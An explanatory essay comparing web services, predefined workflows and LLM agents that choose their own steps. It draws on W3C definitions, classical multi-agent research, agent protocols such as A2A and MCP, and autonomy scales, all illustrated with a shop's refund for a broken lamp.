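# Services and agents in software: what changes when a program chooses how to reach a goal

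## What services, workflows and agents are

In software, a service is a capability that one party offers to others through a published interface, such as a function that refunds a card payment. It runs when a caller sends a request, and both parties know beforehand what the request should do. An agent is software that receives a goal and chooses, while it runs, which actions to take towards it. For example, an agent might receive a customer's complaint, look into the order and work out how to settle the matter.

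An agent does most of its work by calling services. A shop whose website already calls a refund service can let an agent call the same service without changing it. In ordinary software, a programmer or a member of staff decides whether a refund is due, how large it should be, and what should happen before and after it, but an agent leaves many of these decisions open until the program is running. The choices left to software at run time are its discretion, and a plain service has none.

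### Services and their contracts

In the early 2000s, a working group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that sets technical standards for the web, tried to give software developers a common vocabulary for services. The resulting document, *Web Services Architecture* (Booth, Haas and colleagues, 2004), defines a web service as software built for machine-to-machine interaction over a network, with an interface description that other programs can process. The definition also names formats common at the time, SOAP for messages and WSDL for descriptions, but the underlying concepts do not depend on them.

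The scheme depends largely on separating a service from the program that carries it out. The owner can replace the program with one written in a different language, and callers are still using the same service as long as the functionality is the same. Booth and colleagues deliberately leave the workings of the program out of their architecture. For example, when a caller asks for a database update, the architecture covers the public request and confirmation but not the update itself, which is usually private.

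For a swap like that to go unnoticed, caller and provider need a stable agreement, the service contract, which consists of an interface and semantics. The interface specifies the message format, data types, transport protocol and network address. But it can leave out the most important part, which is what the service does. Depositing money in an account and withdrawing it, for example, typically take the same inputs and differ only in their effect. The semantics are the expected effects of the service. Booth and colleagues call them a "contract" between the owner and whoever makes the call, but they use the word loosely, since the contract may be written or tacit, a legal document or an informal understanding. As description languages get better at expressing effects, more of the semantics can move into the interface description.

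Every service also has an owner, a person or organisation, and the program acts on the owner's behalf. The program that calls the service acts for somebody too. Whoever a piece of software acts for is its principal. Booth and colleagues care about principals because services often use things that belong to someone, and a call can move money or create legal obligations.

W3C calls the program on either side of the exchange an "agent", which can mislead present-day readers. *Web Services Glossary* (Haas and Brown, 2004) defines an agent as a program acting on behalf of a person or organisation. The definition doesn't require the program to choose anything, so it covers a script that only forwards temperature readings. "Program" is the safer word for this meaning.

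Services have goals, as agents do. In the W3C scheme, each task that a service performs has a goal state, a condition that holds in the world once the task has succeeded. For a bookseller's service, the goal state might be that a legitimate customer has bought a book. Booth and colleagues include goal states so that there is a way to declare success. A refund service likewise has a purpose, which is that the customer has the money back, but the owner chose that purpose and a programmer has already turned it into steps. Haas and Brown describe an orchestration, the arrangement by which one service invokes others in a set sequence, as the pattern a program "must follow in order to achieve its goal". An agent in the present-day sense is given a goal but not the pattern for achieving it.

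### The loop that turns a language model into an agent

For a long time there was little agreement on what "agent" meant in its present-day sense. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, recalls collecting 211 definitions on Twitter and using a language model to sort them into 13 groups. The problem is older than language models, and he quotes a 1994 complaint that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed researchers on agents just as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed the rest of the field. By September 2025 he thought that the people who build these systems had more or less agreed on a definition, which he adopted: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

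A large language model (LLM) is a system trained to continue text. It takes in text and produces text, and can't look up an order or send an email on its own. Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that a model keeps nothing between prompts, so the software around it has to store the conversation and replay all of it each time. This software, called the harness, is ordinary code that carries requests and results between the model and everything else. A tool is a function or service that the harness makes available to the model.

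Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* gives a very similar account for the Claude models. Without the product detail, it goes like this:

1. The harness puts together a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the goal.
2. The model replies with text, with a request to call a tool on particular inputs, or with both.
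3. The harness checks the request against its permissions and, if they allow it, runs the tool.
4. The harness adds the request and the tool's output to the prompt and sends all of it back to the model.
5. The cycle goes on until a reply contains no tool request, or until the run hits a limit or an error.

In steps 2 and 3, the model only emits a structured request, and other code carries it out or refuses it. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a developer can approve some tools in advance, block others, or require a person's approval for every call. The run continues after a refusal. The harness returns the refusal to the model as the result of the call, and the model typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

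These controls don't cover every tool an agent can use. Bolin points out that the sandbox in Codex (a restricted area that limits which files and networks a command can reach) covers only the built-in tool for running shell commands. Tools that a user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking agents to outside services, have to enforce their own limits.

Anthropic describes a short run in which a developer asks for a fix to the failing tests in one file. The model first asks to run the tests, and three fail. It then asks to read the file and its tests. Next it requests an edit and another test run, and all the tests pass. Its fourth reply contains only a sentence reporting the fix, with no tool request, and the loop ends. Nobody specified this order. The full sequence of actions and observations in a run is called its trajectory. The same request may produce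 a different trajectory next time because, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Building Effective AI Agents*, agents are not deterministic between runs.

An agent carries its context from step to step. This context includes the instructions, the tool descriptions, and every message, request and result so far. It serves as the agent's short-term memory, and each new choice depends on it. Willison treats long-term memory as another set of tools, for saving notes and fetching them later. A model can process only so much text in one request, and Bolin notes that an agent making hundreds of tool calls could reach that limit. Codex then compacts the conversation, which means replacing it with a shorter stand-in. Anthropic's harness similarly summarises older messages, and the company warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. A rule such as "never refund more than £100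 without asking" therefore doesn't belong in the opening message of a long run. Anthropic advises keeping lasting rules in a file that the harness sends again with every request.

Willison reads the words "to achieve a goal" as implying a stopping condition. In practice, the loop usually stops when the model's reply contains no tool request, which is only an indirect sign of whether the goal has been met. The last message may report finished work, but according to Bolin it may equally be a question for the user. Developers can also cap the number of turns or the money spent. In Anthropic's kit both caps are off by default, and a cap of two tool-using turns would have ended the test repair before the edit. With a W3C goal state, by contrast, success means that a stated condition holds. The basic loop has no such condition unless a developer adds one, such as a check that runs whenever the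 agent finishes. Test repair is an easy case because the tests supply the condition and the model can ask to run them.

Willison considered adding "set by a user" after "goal" but decided against it, because in some systems one model sets the goal for another. Delegation means handing over a goal with the authority to act on it. A chain of delegation can begin with a person and continue from model to model.

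Definitions written for wider audiences tend to describe behaviour and omit the mechanism. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, which summarises a survey of existing definitions, defines an AI agent as any system that perceives its environment and acts on it with some independence, using tools when a goal requires them. This includes systems that fit Willison's definition, tools in a loop, but also many others. Willison's definition is narrower and easier to apply because one can inspect a system to see whether it has the loop.

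### Workflows

A language model with access to tools is an agent only if it also controls the steps. Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang make this distinction in *Building effective agents*, which Anthropic published in December 2024. In a workflow, models and tools run along "predefined code paths", whereas in an agent, the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". One of their workflows has a model write an outline, checks that the outline meets certain criteria, and then has the model write the document. The model does the writing, but the code determines which step comes next. This is close to what Haas and Brown meant by orchestration, with a language model performing some of the steps.

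OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* puts the boundary in the same place: an application that includes a language model but does not use it to control the order of execution is not an agent. The vocabulary differs, however. OpenAI uses "workflow" for any sequence of steps that serves a user's goal, so that on its usage agents perform workflows, whereas for Anthropic a system is one or the other. Anthropic's is the more useful sense here, and on it a workflow is a system in which code written in advance fixes the order of steps, even if a model carries out some of them. (Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents where the steps are hard to predict.)

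The line between workflows and agents is less clear than the definitions suggest. Anthropic lists a pattern called orchestrator-workers among its workflows. In this pattern, a central model breaks a task into parts, hands them to other models and combines the results. The central model chooses the parts based on the input rather than following a predefined list, so by Anthropic's own wording, a model directs at least some of the process. The pattern presumably counts as a workflow because these three steps are always the same, but the central model could still have considerable discretion in how it carries them out.

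### One complaint, three systems

Suppose an online shop sells a customer two lamps at £40 each in order 1182. One arrives broken, and the customer writes to ask for a refund.

The simplest relevant software is a service, refund(order, amount). Its contract says that it returns the stated amount to the card that paid for the order, or returns an error if the order does not exist or the amount is more than remains to be refunded. Real refund services work similarly. The one offered by the payments company Stripe lets a caller refund all or part of a payment and repeat partial refunds until nothing is left, after which a further attempt produces an error. In the shop, a member of staff reads the complaint, decides on £40 and calls the service. The programmer has already fixed the steps inside the service, and the employee chooses everything around them. The service records that £40 of order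 1182 was refunded, but records nothing about the lamp. It stops once it has returned a confirmation or an error.

If the employee makes the same call again by mistake, the service pays out another £40, as its contract allows, since £40 of the order remains. In Haas and Brown's glossary, an interaction is idempotent if doing it several times has the same results as doing it once. The partial refund specified above is not idempotent.

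The shop could also build a workflow. A web form collects the complaint, the order number and the item. Code passes the text to a language model and asks for one of three labels: damaged item, late delivery or other. If the label is "damaged item", the code calls refund with the item's price. Otherwise, it sends the complaint to a member of staff. The programmer chose both paths, and the model affects what happens only through the label it returns. A wrong label can still make the shop pay money it does not owe or withhold money it does. Someone could map every possible sequence of steps before the first complaint arrives. The workflow keeps only the values its code passes along (label, order number, amount) and stops at the end of the path it takes.

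The agent gets the complaint, the instruction "resolve this complaint", and three tools, which look up orders, make refunds and send email. Anthropic names customer support as one of two especially promising uses of agents and mentions refunds among the actions that tools can handle, so this set-up is realistic. In a likely trajectory, the model requests order 1182, which lists two lamps at £40 each, then requests refund(1182, 40) and an apology email stating the amount, and finally replies without a tool request. But it could also email the customer for a photograph first, refund the full £80 because the lamps were a pair, or apologise and refund nothing. These are all ways of trying to resolve the complaint, and the model, rather than the instruction or the code, chooses among them one step at a time, based on what the previous step returned.

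The agent's memory is its context, which by the end holds the instruction, the customer's own words, the order record, the refund confirmation and the email. The agent stops when the model's reply contains no tool request, or when it reaches a cap, if the shop has set one. The loop can therefore end normally with the complaint unresolved, for example if the model sends an email promising a refund but never requests the refund. Somebody has to arrange for a person or a program to check whether the complaint is resolved.

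All three systems use the same refund service, and its contract still limits what they can refund. An agent that calls refund twice by mistake can lose the shop £40 on this order, but no sequence of calls can return more than the £80 the customer paid. The email tool has no comparable limit, so the agent could use it to promise anything.

### Where the disagreements lie

People can accept all of this and still disagree about what it means. Some think that choosing actions at run time makes an agent a different kind of thing from a service. Others think the difference is one of degree, or even of how somebody prefers to describe a system, and they can cite the orchestrator that Anthropic classes as a workflow. Other writers would put the agent behind a service interface, with an identity, stated limits and logs, so that outsiders deal with an agentic service under contract. W3C's approach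 allows this because it does not consider how the program works inside. Still others recommend that developers build services instead of agents.

In practice, the views differ on testing, authority and responsibility. The first issue is whether an agent can be tested the way a service is. A call to refund has a correct result that a test can check, but the correct trajectory for "resolve this complaint" is much less obvious. The second is whose authority the agent is using when it acts on a customer's words with the shop's tools and money. The third is who is responsible for the extra £40 if the agent pays out £80 for one broken lamp when only £40 was due.

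## The view that agents differ from services in kind

Computer scientists were building software agents and debating how they differ from services long before language models could call tools. During the 1990s, a research field called multi-agent systems developed around programs that pursue goals, exchange messages and sometimes compete. Web services arrived soon afterwards and had much in common with these agents. Huhns (2002), in *Agents as Web Services*, points out that both depend on directories where programs list what they can do so that other programs can find them. He and other agent researchers still held that agents have something services lack.

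The claim that agents differ from services in kind is stronger than the claim that they differ in ability. A refund service that becomes faster or handles ten more currencies is still a refund service. The stronger claim holds only if agents have some property that improvements like these can't give a service, and that would make any service that acquired it an agent.

### What the classical researchers meant by an agent

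Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings gave a classic definition in 1995. In the version that Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, repeats, an agent is a computing system in some environment that can act flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives. Payne (2008), in *Web Services from an Agent Perspective*, compares agents and services through a list of five characteristics that Jennings drew up. On that list, an agent

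- solves problems, and has clear boundaries and interfaces;
- works in an environment that it can only partly observe and control;
- has a role with particular objectives;
- controls its own internal state and its own behaviour;
- responds to changes in good time, and also takes the initiative.

Several of these properties also fit a refund service, which has a clear interface and a particular job, and has access to very little information about its surroundings. Payne admits that the comparison is "problematic", since a developer could build an agent out of web service technology or put adaptive mechanisms inside a service. If there is a difference in kind, it has to come from an agent's control over its own behaviour and from its taking the initiative.

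The best-known design for giving a program that control is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which researchers adapted in the 1990s from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on human practical reasoning. Botti describes it as a loop in which the agent updates its beliefs from what it perceives, works out which outcomes it could now pursue (its desires), commits to some of them (its intentions), acts, and starts again.

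Suppose the shop from the lamp complaint had built a BDI agent. Its beliefs would include that order 1182 contained two lamps and that the customer reports one of them broken. Its desires might be to settle the complaint, to see a photograph of the damage and to keep refunds low, which can conflict. If it chooses to refund £40, that becomes an intention, which the agent keeps until the refund is complete, proves impossible or gives way to something more important. Without such commitments, it would have to plan from scratch at every step.

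Payne calls these mental notions programming abstractions. In a BDI program, beliefs and intentions are data structures that a programmer can inspect, so the vocabulary need not imply a mind. The model does make precise the stage that the classical researchers thought a service lacked, in which the program decides what to do between receiving a request and acting on it.

### Contrasts that have since disappeared

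Huhns lists five ways in which agents go beyond web services:

- **Awareness.** A service knows about itself but not about its clients. An agent builds up a picture of the others it deals with and can, for example, treat a repeat customer better.
- **Vocabulary.** If client and provider use different ontologies (formal definitions of the terms in some domain), the client cannot make sense of the service's answer. Agents can reconcile the two.
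- **Communication.** A service is passive until somebody calls it, while an agent can send an alert when something new turns up.
- **Autonomy.** An agent takes account of other agents but decides for itself which commitments to enter into.
- **Cooperation.** Agents form teams that offer larger services than any one of them could.

He limited some of these remarks to services "as currently defined and used". On communication, he complained that the standards of 2002 did not even let a client subscribe to a service and receive periodic updates. Services can now do this. *Leveraging the Learning Curve* (Casals and Brandão, 2025) describes a publish-subscribe arrangement in which one service sends a notice that some data has changed, and the services that have subscribed react to it. For example, a courier's service can notify the shop that a parcel has arrived, and the shop's code can then email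 the customer. Neither service has gained any discretion, because a programmer decided in advance which event leads to which message.

Composing services has also become routine. Huhns imagined a merchant combining its own notices with the shipper's service so that customers could follow a purchase in real time, which is now common in online shops. By the time Piunti, Ricci and Santi proposed agents as a way to program such systems, in *SOA/WS Applications using Cognitive Agents working in CArtAgO Environments*, they could take it for granted that several services combine into a collective one. Most composition of this sort is a workflow. The code calls the warehouse, then the courier, then the email service, and none of these services needs information about the workflow as a whole.

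A service needs little more than a database to keep track of its clients. One that looks up a customer's past orders and applies a discount has client information that Huhns's services lacked, but it still follows its programmer's steps. Payne draws the contrast better. He argues that because a service generally reacts to requests, it processes only the knowledge its developer thought necessary at design time, so it can't use a helpful fact that nobody anticipated. If the customer mentions that the second lamp flickers, the shop's workflow drops the detail because it has no field for it, whereas the agent has the whole letter in its context and may act on it.

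A language model inside an otherwise ordinary service can translate between the vocabularies of two suppliers' catalogues. This lets the service do more, but does not change the order of its steps.

Payne adds a contrast of his own, which holds up less well today than the others. He writes that web services were traditionally transient and stateless. A server creates one for each request, in huge numbers if necessary, while an agent persists and serves its peers one at a time. Present-day LLM agents are often closer to his description of services. The harness, rather than the model, stores the conversation, so an operator can start a thousand copies of the same agent in parallel. Many services, meanwhile, keep records for years, so how long a program persists is a poor guide to whether it is a service or an agent.

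### Acting without a call

Initiative does not reliably separate agents from services, though it looks more promising as a dividing line because a plain service waits for a request. Thomas Erl, who wrote several textbooks on service-oriented architecture, uses the term "service agent" for an event-driven program that intercepts messages on their way between services. Such a program might check a message's security details or write it to a log. It starts work whenever a suitable message passes, without being called, and does the same thing every time. A nightly job that reminds customers about unpaid invoices also acts without a request and without choosing anything.

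Payne argues that a service is still reactive when it contacts another service while carrying out its task. The contact can look like initiative from outside, but it is one of "the prescribed actions" that the original message set off. The shop's agent also does nothing until a complaint arrives, so having a trigger can't be what makes the refund service less proactive. The difference is that nobody prescribed what the agent does next.

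Botti explains proactivity as action directed at a goal, where the program does more than respond to its surroundings. On that reading, taking the initiative largely means choosing the steps. An agent that asks a customer for a photograph has taken the initiative in this sense, even if it started only in response to a message.

Payne allows that a developer could build proactivity into a web service, but says that this would bring many notions of agency into its design. The distinction between services and agents can still be tested, because a developer can see whether a program's code fixes the next action or leaves it open without first deciding what to call the program. By this test, a service becomes an agent when it is given the choice of steps, not when it gains triggers, subscriptions or memory. Without such a test, any service that showed the supposedly missing property could be relabelled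 an agent, and the claim that the two differ could never be wrong.

### Choosing which services to call

Ian Dickinson and Michael Wooldridge put this choice at the centre of their 2005 paper, *Agents are not (just) web services*. Casals and Brandão quote its claim that "agents provide a distinctive additional capability in mediating user goals to determine service invocations". In the shop example, the customer wants the broken lamp put right, the available services look up orders and move money, and someone or something has to decide which services to call. A member of staff could do this, or a programmer could do it in advance, as in the workflow, but here the agent does it.

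Payne traces the difference to how engineers build services and agents. The designer of a web service typically turns a goal into an explicit workflow and checks it before anyone uses it. An agent breaks the problem down while it runs, and it can do each part itself, delegate it or coordinate with others. He therefore expects the agent to adapt better to changing circumstances.

The same division of labour appears in a comparison with the Grid, an effort to share computing resources securely across many organisations. In *Brain meets brawn* (2004), Foster, Jennings and Kesselman wrote that the Grid community had concentrated on "brawn", meaning reliable infrastructure and tools, and the agent community on "brain", meaning problem solvers that act flexibly in uncertain surroundings. They saw the two as converging, since agent systems needed robust infrastructure. Piunti and colleagues built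 a similar split into a programming platform. Their agents pursue goals and hold the logic of a task, while "artifacts" provide functions and do nothing towards a goal until an agent uses them. To call a web service, an agent creates an artifact from the service's interface description and operates it. LLM agents use tools in the same way, though the terms differ.

An agent's choice of steps also has effects that a caller can measure. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026), which treats the relation between agents and services as an open debate, observes that traditional services have fairly stable costs and performance, while agents vary in their actions, resource use and results. It warns that treating an agent as a conventional service risks hiding cost, delay and confidence from those who depend on it. Uncertain output alone does not set agents apart, because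 the language model in the shop's complaint workflow may also pick the wrong label. But the workflow makes one model call per complaint, which the shop can budget for, while the agent may make three calls or thirty, depending on what it finds.

The classical researchers' own definition of an agent does not require this choice. Botti's first example is a thermostat, which perceives the temperature, compares it with the set point and switches the heater on or off. The reactive agent in Singh's course slides, *Service-Oriented Computing* (2019), is a short loop that senses the environment, picks an action using a set of rules and carries it out. If following a fixed rule such as "below 19 degrees, switch on" makes something an agent, then the shop's workflow is one too, because it follows the rule "if the label is damaged item, call refund". Yet Botti also writes that autonomy, initiative and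 the rest distinguish an intelligent agent from a program "acting in a predefined way". It is hard to maintain both claims. A defender of the difference in kind does better to exclude the thermostat by defining an agent as software that chooses its actions towards a goal at run time.

BDI agents still count as agents on this view, though they have less freedom to choose than one might expect. Botti notes that a hard-coded BDI agent has only a fixed library of plans. Its programmer wrote every plan, and the agent chooses which to follow and when to abandon one. An LLM agent can put together a sequence of steps that no programmer wrote.

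### The ability to say no

The boldest of the classical contrasts is that an agent can refuse a task. Payne describes an agent as typically designed to maximise some utility, a score for how well an outcome serves its objectives. Before taking on a task, the agent can estimate its net gain. If it expects none, it might not perform the task, "whereas a web service receiving the equivalent request will generally perform the task". For example, a courier's agent that would earn £3 for a same-day collection but expects the detour to cost £5 would decline the job, while a plain booking service would send the van.

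Huhns writes that autonomy is in tension with coordination, because an agent that keeps its commitments has given up some of its freedom. In his account, a responsible agent can still be both autonomous and a useful partner, since it is free to decide which commitments to make and then tries to honour them. The courier's agent may turn down the collection when the shop asks, but if it accepts, the shop should be able to count on the van coming.

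In *Software Agents*, Huhns gives an example where the freedom matters. An application needs to sort some data, and five websites offer sorting. One is faster, another cheaper, another often busy. The application could try them at random until one succeeds, work down a ranked list, or call all five and reconcile the results. It could also invite bids and contract with one provider, or the providers could organise themselves into a team and pass each request to whichever suits it best. Huhns argues that bidding and self-organisation require the services to behave like agents. Providers have to judge which jobs are worth bidding for and, when they work as a team, pass some jobs to other members.

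But ordinary services often refuse requests too. The shop's refund service rejects an amount that is too large. A payment service may turn down a card because a statistical model gives the purchase a high fraud score, and the caller may not know why. The courier's calculation would fit into one line of code (accept if the fee exceeds the cost), which a service could run and publish. Payne's word "generally" allows for such cases, so refusal alone can't be what separates agents from services.

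A service's refusal differs from an agent's in where the decision comes from. When the refund service rejects a £90 refund on an £80 order, it applies a condition that the owner wrote into the contract beforehand. When the shop's agent reads the complaint and apologises without paying, there may be no such condition. The agent had a goal and several ways to pursue it, and it chose one that didn't involve a refund. On this view, refusing is a special case of choosing the steps, in which the software takes none of the steps the caller had in mind. The ability to refuse is therefore a useful sign of discretion but not a second, independent criterion.

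LLM agents only partly fit Payne's account of refusal. His agent has been given a utility to maximise, so he can say that it declines a task because doing it would not increase that utility. The shop's LLM agent has no such utility. It may decline for any of three reasons, which look much the same to the customer: its instructions forbid the refund, the model's training steers it away from some requests, or it has concluded that no money is due.

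A provider's discretion also burdens the caller. In another of Huhns's examples, a program calls a busy service, which passes the request to another provider. That provider does the work and replies, but the program fails because it expected an answer from the service it had called. Programs that deal with agents need some way to handle replies that postpone the work, ask the caller for something, or refuse the request.

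### Separate protocols for tools and for agents

Two current protocols make much the same distinction. MCP presents an outside capability to an agent as a tool with a name, a description and a schema that formally defines the inputs it accepts. The tool may also have an output schema. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets one agent hand work to another. Its specification treats the receiving agent as opaque, so the sender cannot see its tools, memory or plans. The sender describes its request in a message, and both agents track the work as a task with an identifier and a state.

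Suppose that the courier broke the lamp and runs an agent for damage claims. The shop's agent wants its £40 back, and the exchange might run as follows:

1. The shop's agent reads the courier's Agent Card, a short public file that describes an agent, its skills and where to reach it. It sends a message saying that a lamp in order 1182 arrived broken and asking for compensation.
2. The courier's agent opens a task and returns its identifier. The state is "submitted", and becomes "working" once the agent starts on the claim.
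3. The courier's agent wants to see the packaging. It sets the state to "input-required" and attaches a question. The shop's agent gets a photograph from the customer and sends it under the same identifier, and the state returns to "working".
4. Some hours later the state becomes "completed", and the task now carries a result, which A2A calls an artifact. Here it is a decision to pay £32.

A finished task can't be restarted, so to dispute the missing £8, the shop's agent starts a new task, which it can link to the old one. The agent doesn't have to stay idle while the task is in progress, because it can check the task's state periodically or have the courier's side notify it of changes. These notifications are a present-day version of the subscription that Huhns could not find.

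The task could have ended in other ways. "Canceled" means that the work stopped on request, "failed" that the agent could not finish it, and "rejected" that the agent decided not to take it on. The protocol reflects Payne's contrast by separating "rejected" from "failed", a distinction agent researchers had made before. From the late 1990s the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body for the field, published a language for messages between agents. Casals and Brandão explain that the language builds on speech-act theory, the philosophical account of how people do things by saying things, and that each message has a type corresponding to an act. FIPA has separate message types for agreeing to a request, refusing it, and reporting a failure after agreeing.

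The protocols differ less than they did in how long the work can take. In November 2025 MCP gained experimental support for long-running tasks, which can pause to ask the caller for input. That version had states for tasks that fail and tasks that the caller cancels, but none for tasks that the provider declines.

Whether a given program is an agent depends on how it works inside, which the protocols don't regulate. They regulate what passes between two programs, and A2A is designed to hide the inner workings of the program on the other side. The courier's Agent Card could belong to a fixed workflow that asks everyone for a photograph and rejects any claim more than 30 days old, and the shop's agent would see the same states. A developer can also put an agent behind an MCP tool. The protocols do show that their designers expected callers to need different things from a tool and from an agent.

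### Are LLM agents the same kind of agent?

This matters for present-day systems only if LLM agents are agents in the classical sense. Botti insists that they are. "Agentic AI", in his view, is mostly a new label for what researchers have called intelligent agents since the 1990s, and "multiagentic" systems are multi-agent systems. In IBM's example of a smart home, one system coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, the lights and the appliances to save energy, as the owner wants. Botti finds nothing conceptually new in this example. An LLM agent must still act without constant supervision, respond to new information, set itself intermediate goals and communicate with others.

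A language model can break an arbitrary instruction into steps, which Botti calls a leap compared with an agent limited to its library of plans. But he complains that developers neglect what earlier research on agents already worked out. Researchers in that field studied negotiation, argumentation, trust and reputation, and built standards so that agents from different makers could work together. When LLM agents get stuck asking each other questions in a loop, Botti sees a coordination problem for which tools exist. He also objects to treating "agent" and "LLM" as synonyms, since an agent may just as well run on rules, learned policies or a mixture of techniques.

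Botti is persuasive about the general properties, but the match is looser at the level of design, especially with the BDI model. A BDI agent stores its beliefs and intentions in separate structures and has explicit conditions for dropping an intention. An LLM agent running the basic loop keeps facts, instructions, plans and abandoned ideas together as text in its context, and nothing in the loop marks any of that text as a commitment. If a run ends before a promised refund is paid, no part of the program detects that an intention was still open. Summarising a long conversation can also remove the promise from the context.

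Developers can restore some of this. Some harnesses have the model keep a written to-do list, a rough record of its intentions, and a check at the end of the run can compare the list with what the agent did. The shop could have its code record every promised refund and keep the complaint open until the refund service confirms the payment. An LLM agent has the discretion that Payne and Huhns thought services lacked, usually far more than their own agents had, but it doesn't automatically have the commitments that were supposed to make that discretion dependable.

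## The view that the difference lies in degree or description

A thermostat follows one fixed rule, a BDI agent picks from a library of plans, and an LLM agent can put together steps that nobody wrote in advance. These examples suggest that software can have more or less agency, with no natural point at which a service becomes an agent. A separate claim is that agency depends on how people describe a system, so the same program can be an agent under one description and a mere mechanism under another.

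Either claim could be true without the other. Height comes in degrees but doesn't depend on who is looking. Whether a shop is on the left side of the street depends on which way one is walking, but it isn't a matter of degree.

### Agency in degrees

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) reviewed ten definitions of an agent and found no agreement on how agents differ from other programs. One textbook definition included anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. This covers every program if reading input counts as perceiving and producing output counts as acting. Franklin and Graesser's narrower definition requires an autonomous agent to be part of an environment, to sense it and act on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and to affect what it senses later through its actions.

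A payroll program fails this definition because its output doesn't normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then waits to be called again. A thermostat passes, since heating the room changes the temperature it measures next, and Franklin and Graesser accept that result. The shop's refund service comes closer to passing than payroll does, since each refund lowers the balance it checks next time, but it too does nothing between calls. The LLM agent passes while it works on a complaint, because each tool result feeds into the next step, but it is idle between complaints.

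Franklin and Graesser only partly support the idea of degrees, because they wanted a clear line between agents and programs. They expected their definition to fail at the edges, as they thought any definition of a real-world category must. They also sorted agents by optional properties, such as learning, mobility between machines, and flexibility, which means that the agent's actions are not scripted. Those who hold that agents differ from services in kind consider unscripted action the whole difference.

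In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade agency on four scales: autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Each scale has its own levels, so a system gets a profile rather than a single score. The shop's agent might have high autonomy and low generality, while a chatbot without tools can discuss almost any subject but has very low efficacy. Which of them is "more of an agent" depends on how much weight one gives each scale.

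The scale most relevant to running an agent is autonomy. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user:

1. **Operator:** the user directs every action, and the agent acts on command.
2. **Collaborator:** user and agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any point.
3. **Consultant:** the agent leads, but asks the user for expertise and preferences.
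4. **Approver:** the agent involves the user only when it fails, meets a risky situation or needs permission.
5. **Observer:** the user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch, but has no other way to intervene.

Such scales are older than software agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for controlling undersea vehicles remotely. The labels aren't standard, however. In a scale by Morris and colleagues, reviewed in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the "consultant" is the AI, and only a fully autonomous system at the top level is an "agent".

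Feng and colleagues keep autonomy separate from capability. In the shop example, whoever sets up the agent decides its level of autonomy. If the agent settles complaints on its own, staff are observers. If the harness requires approval for refunds above £50, staff become approvers, although the model and its tools are the same.

The scale therefore doesn't measure discretion. The nightly job that sends invoice reminders would be at level 5, even though it makes no choices. The scale is useful for comparing systems that are already agents, but it can't show whether a system is an agent.

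An autonomy scale doesn't measure how much harm a system can do, so *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds a second scale for the reach of a system's actions. A system's autonomy design includes whether a person must approve an action, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself. For example, nobody can recall a shop's apology email once it has been sent, even if a person approved it.

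### Agency as a way of describing a system

In 1995, Wooldridge and Jennings distinguished a weak notion of agency, with properties such as autonomy and initiative, from a stronger one that adds human-like states such as belief and obligation. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) treats this as the first account of agency as a spectrum. But the strong notion raises the question of when a program has beliefs at all.

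In a 1979 essay on ascribing mental qualities to machines, the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested that a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or about right. He thought such descriptions legitimate when they convey the same information about a machine as about a person, and useful when they help people predict or repair the machine. They are easiest to make precise for simple devices like thermostats, but most useful for systems that people only partly understand.

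In 1993 Yoav Shoham, who proposed a style of programming built on beliefs and commitments, used a light switch to show that describing something as an agent may add little. One can describe the switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes somebody wants it to, and flicking it as the way to tell it so. This description is coherent and never makes a wrong prediction, but it adds nothing for anyone who knows how a switch works, because they already have a simpler explanation.

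The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned this contrast into a general account. People who take the physical stance predict a system's behavior from its material and the laws of physics. Those who take the design stance predict it from what the system was built to do. Those who take the intentional stance treat the system as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett thinks the intentional stance is justified where it is useful for prediction. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if the temperature is too low, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature".

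LLM agents fall well on the other side of that border. With randomness switched off, a language model is in principle a fixed function from input text to output text. If the model's billions of learned numbers count as code, one could therefore say that code determines the next action of the shop's agent just as it determines the workflow's. But nobody can predict a refund by reading those numbers, while someone who assumes the agent is trying to settle the complaint can predict its behaviour fairly well. The test of whether a program's code fixes the next action thus depends on a choice of description, and it works because developers use "code" to mean code that a person wrote and can read.

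*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from beliefs to agency as a whole. To be an agent, in their account, a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that judging whether a system meets any of these conditions requires a prior commitment about what counts as meeting it, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

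In the shop, one could draw the agent's boundary around the model alone, which only outputs text, or around the model and harness together, which pay out money. Whether a refund originates in the agent or in the customer's letter depends on which causes one includes. Goals are too easy to assign. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the room to 20 degrees", so some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from empty ones. The workflow treats a broken lamp differently from a late delivery, which is adaptation if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change, because the workflow's rule never does.

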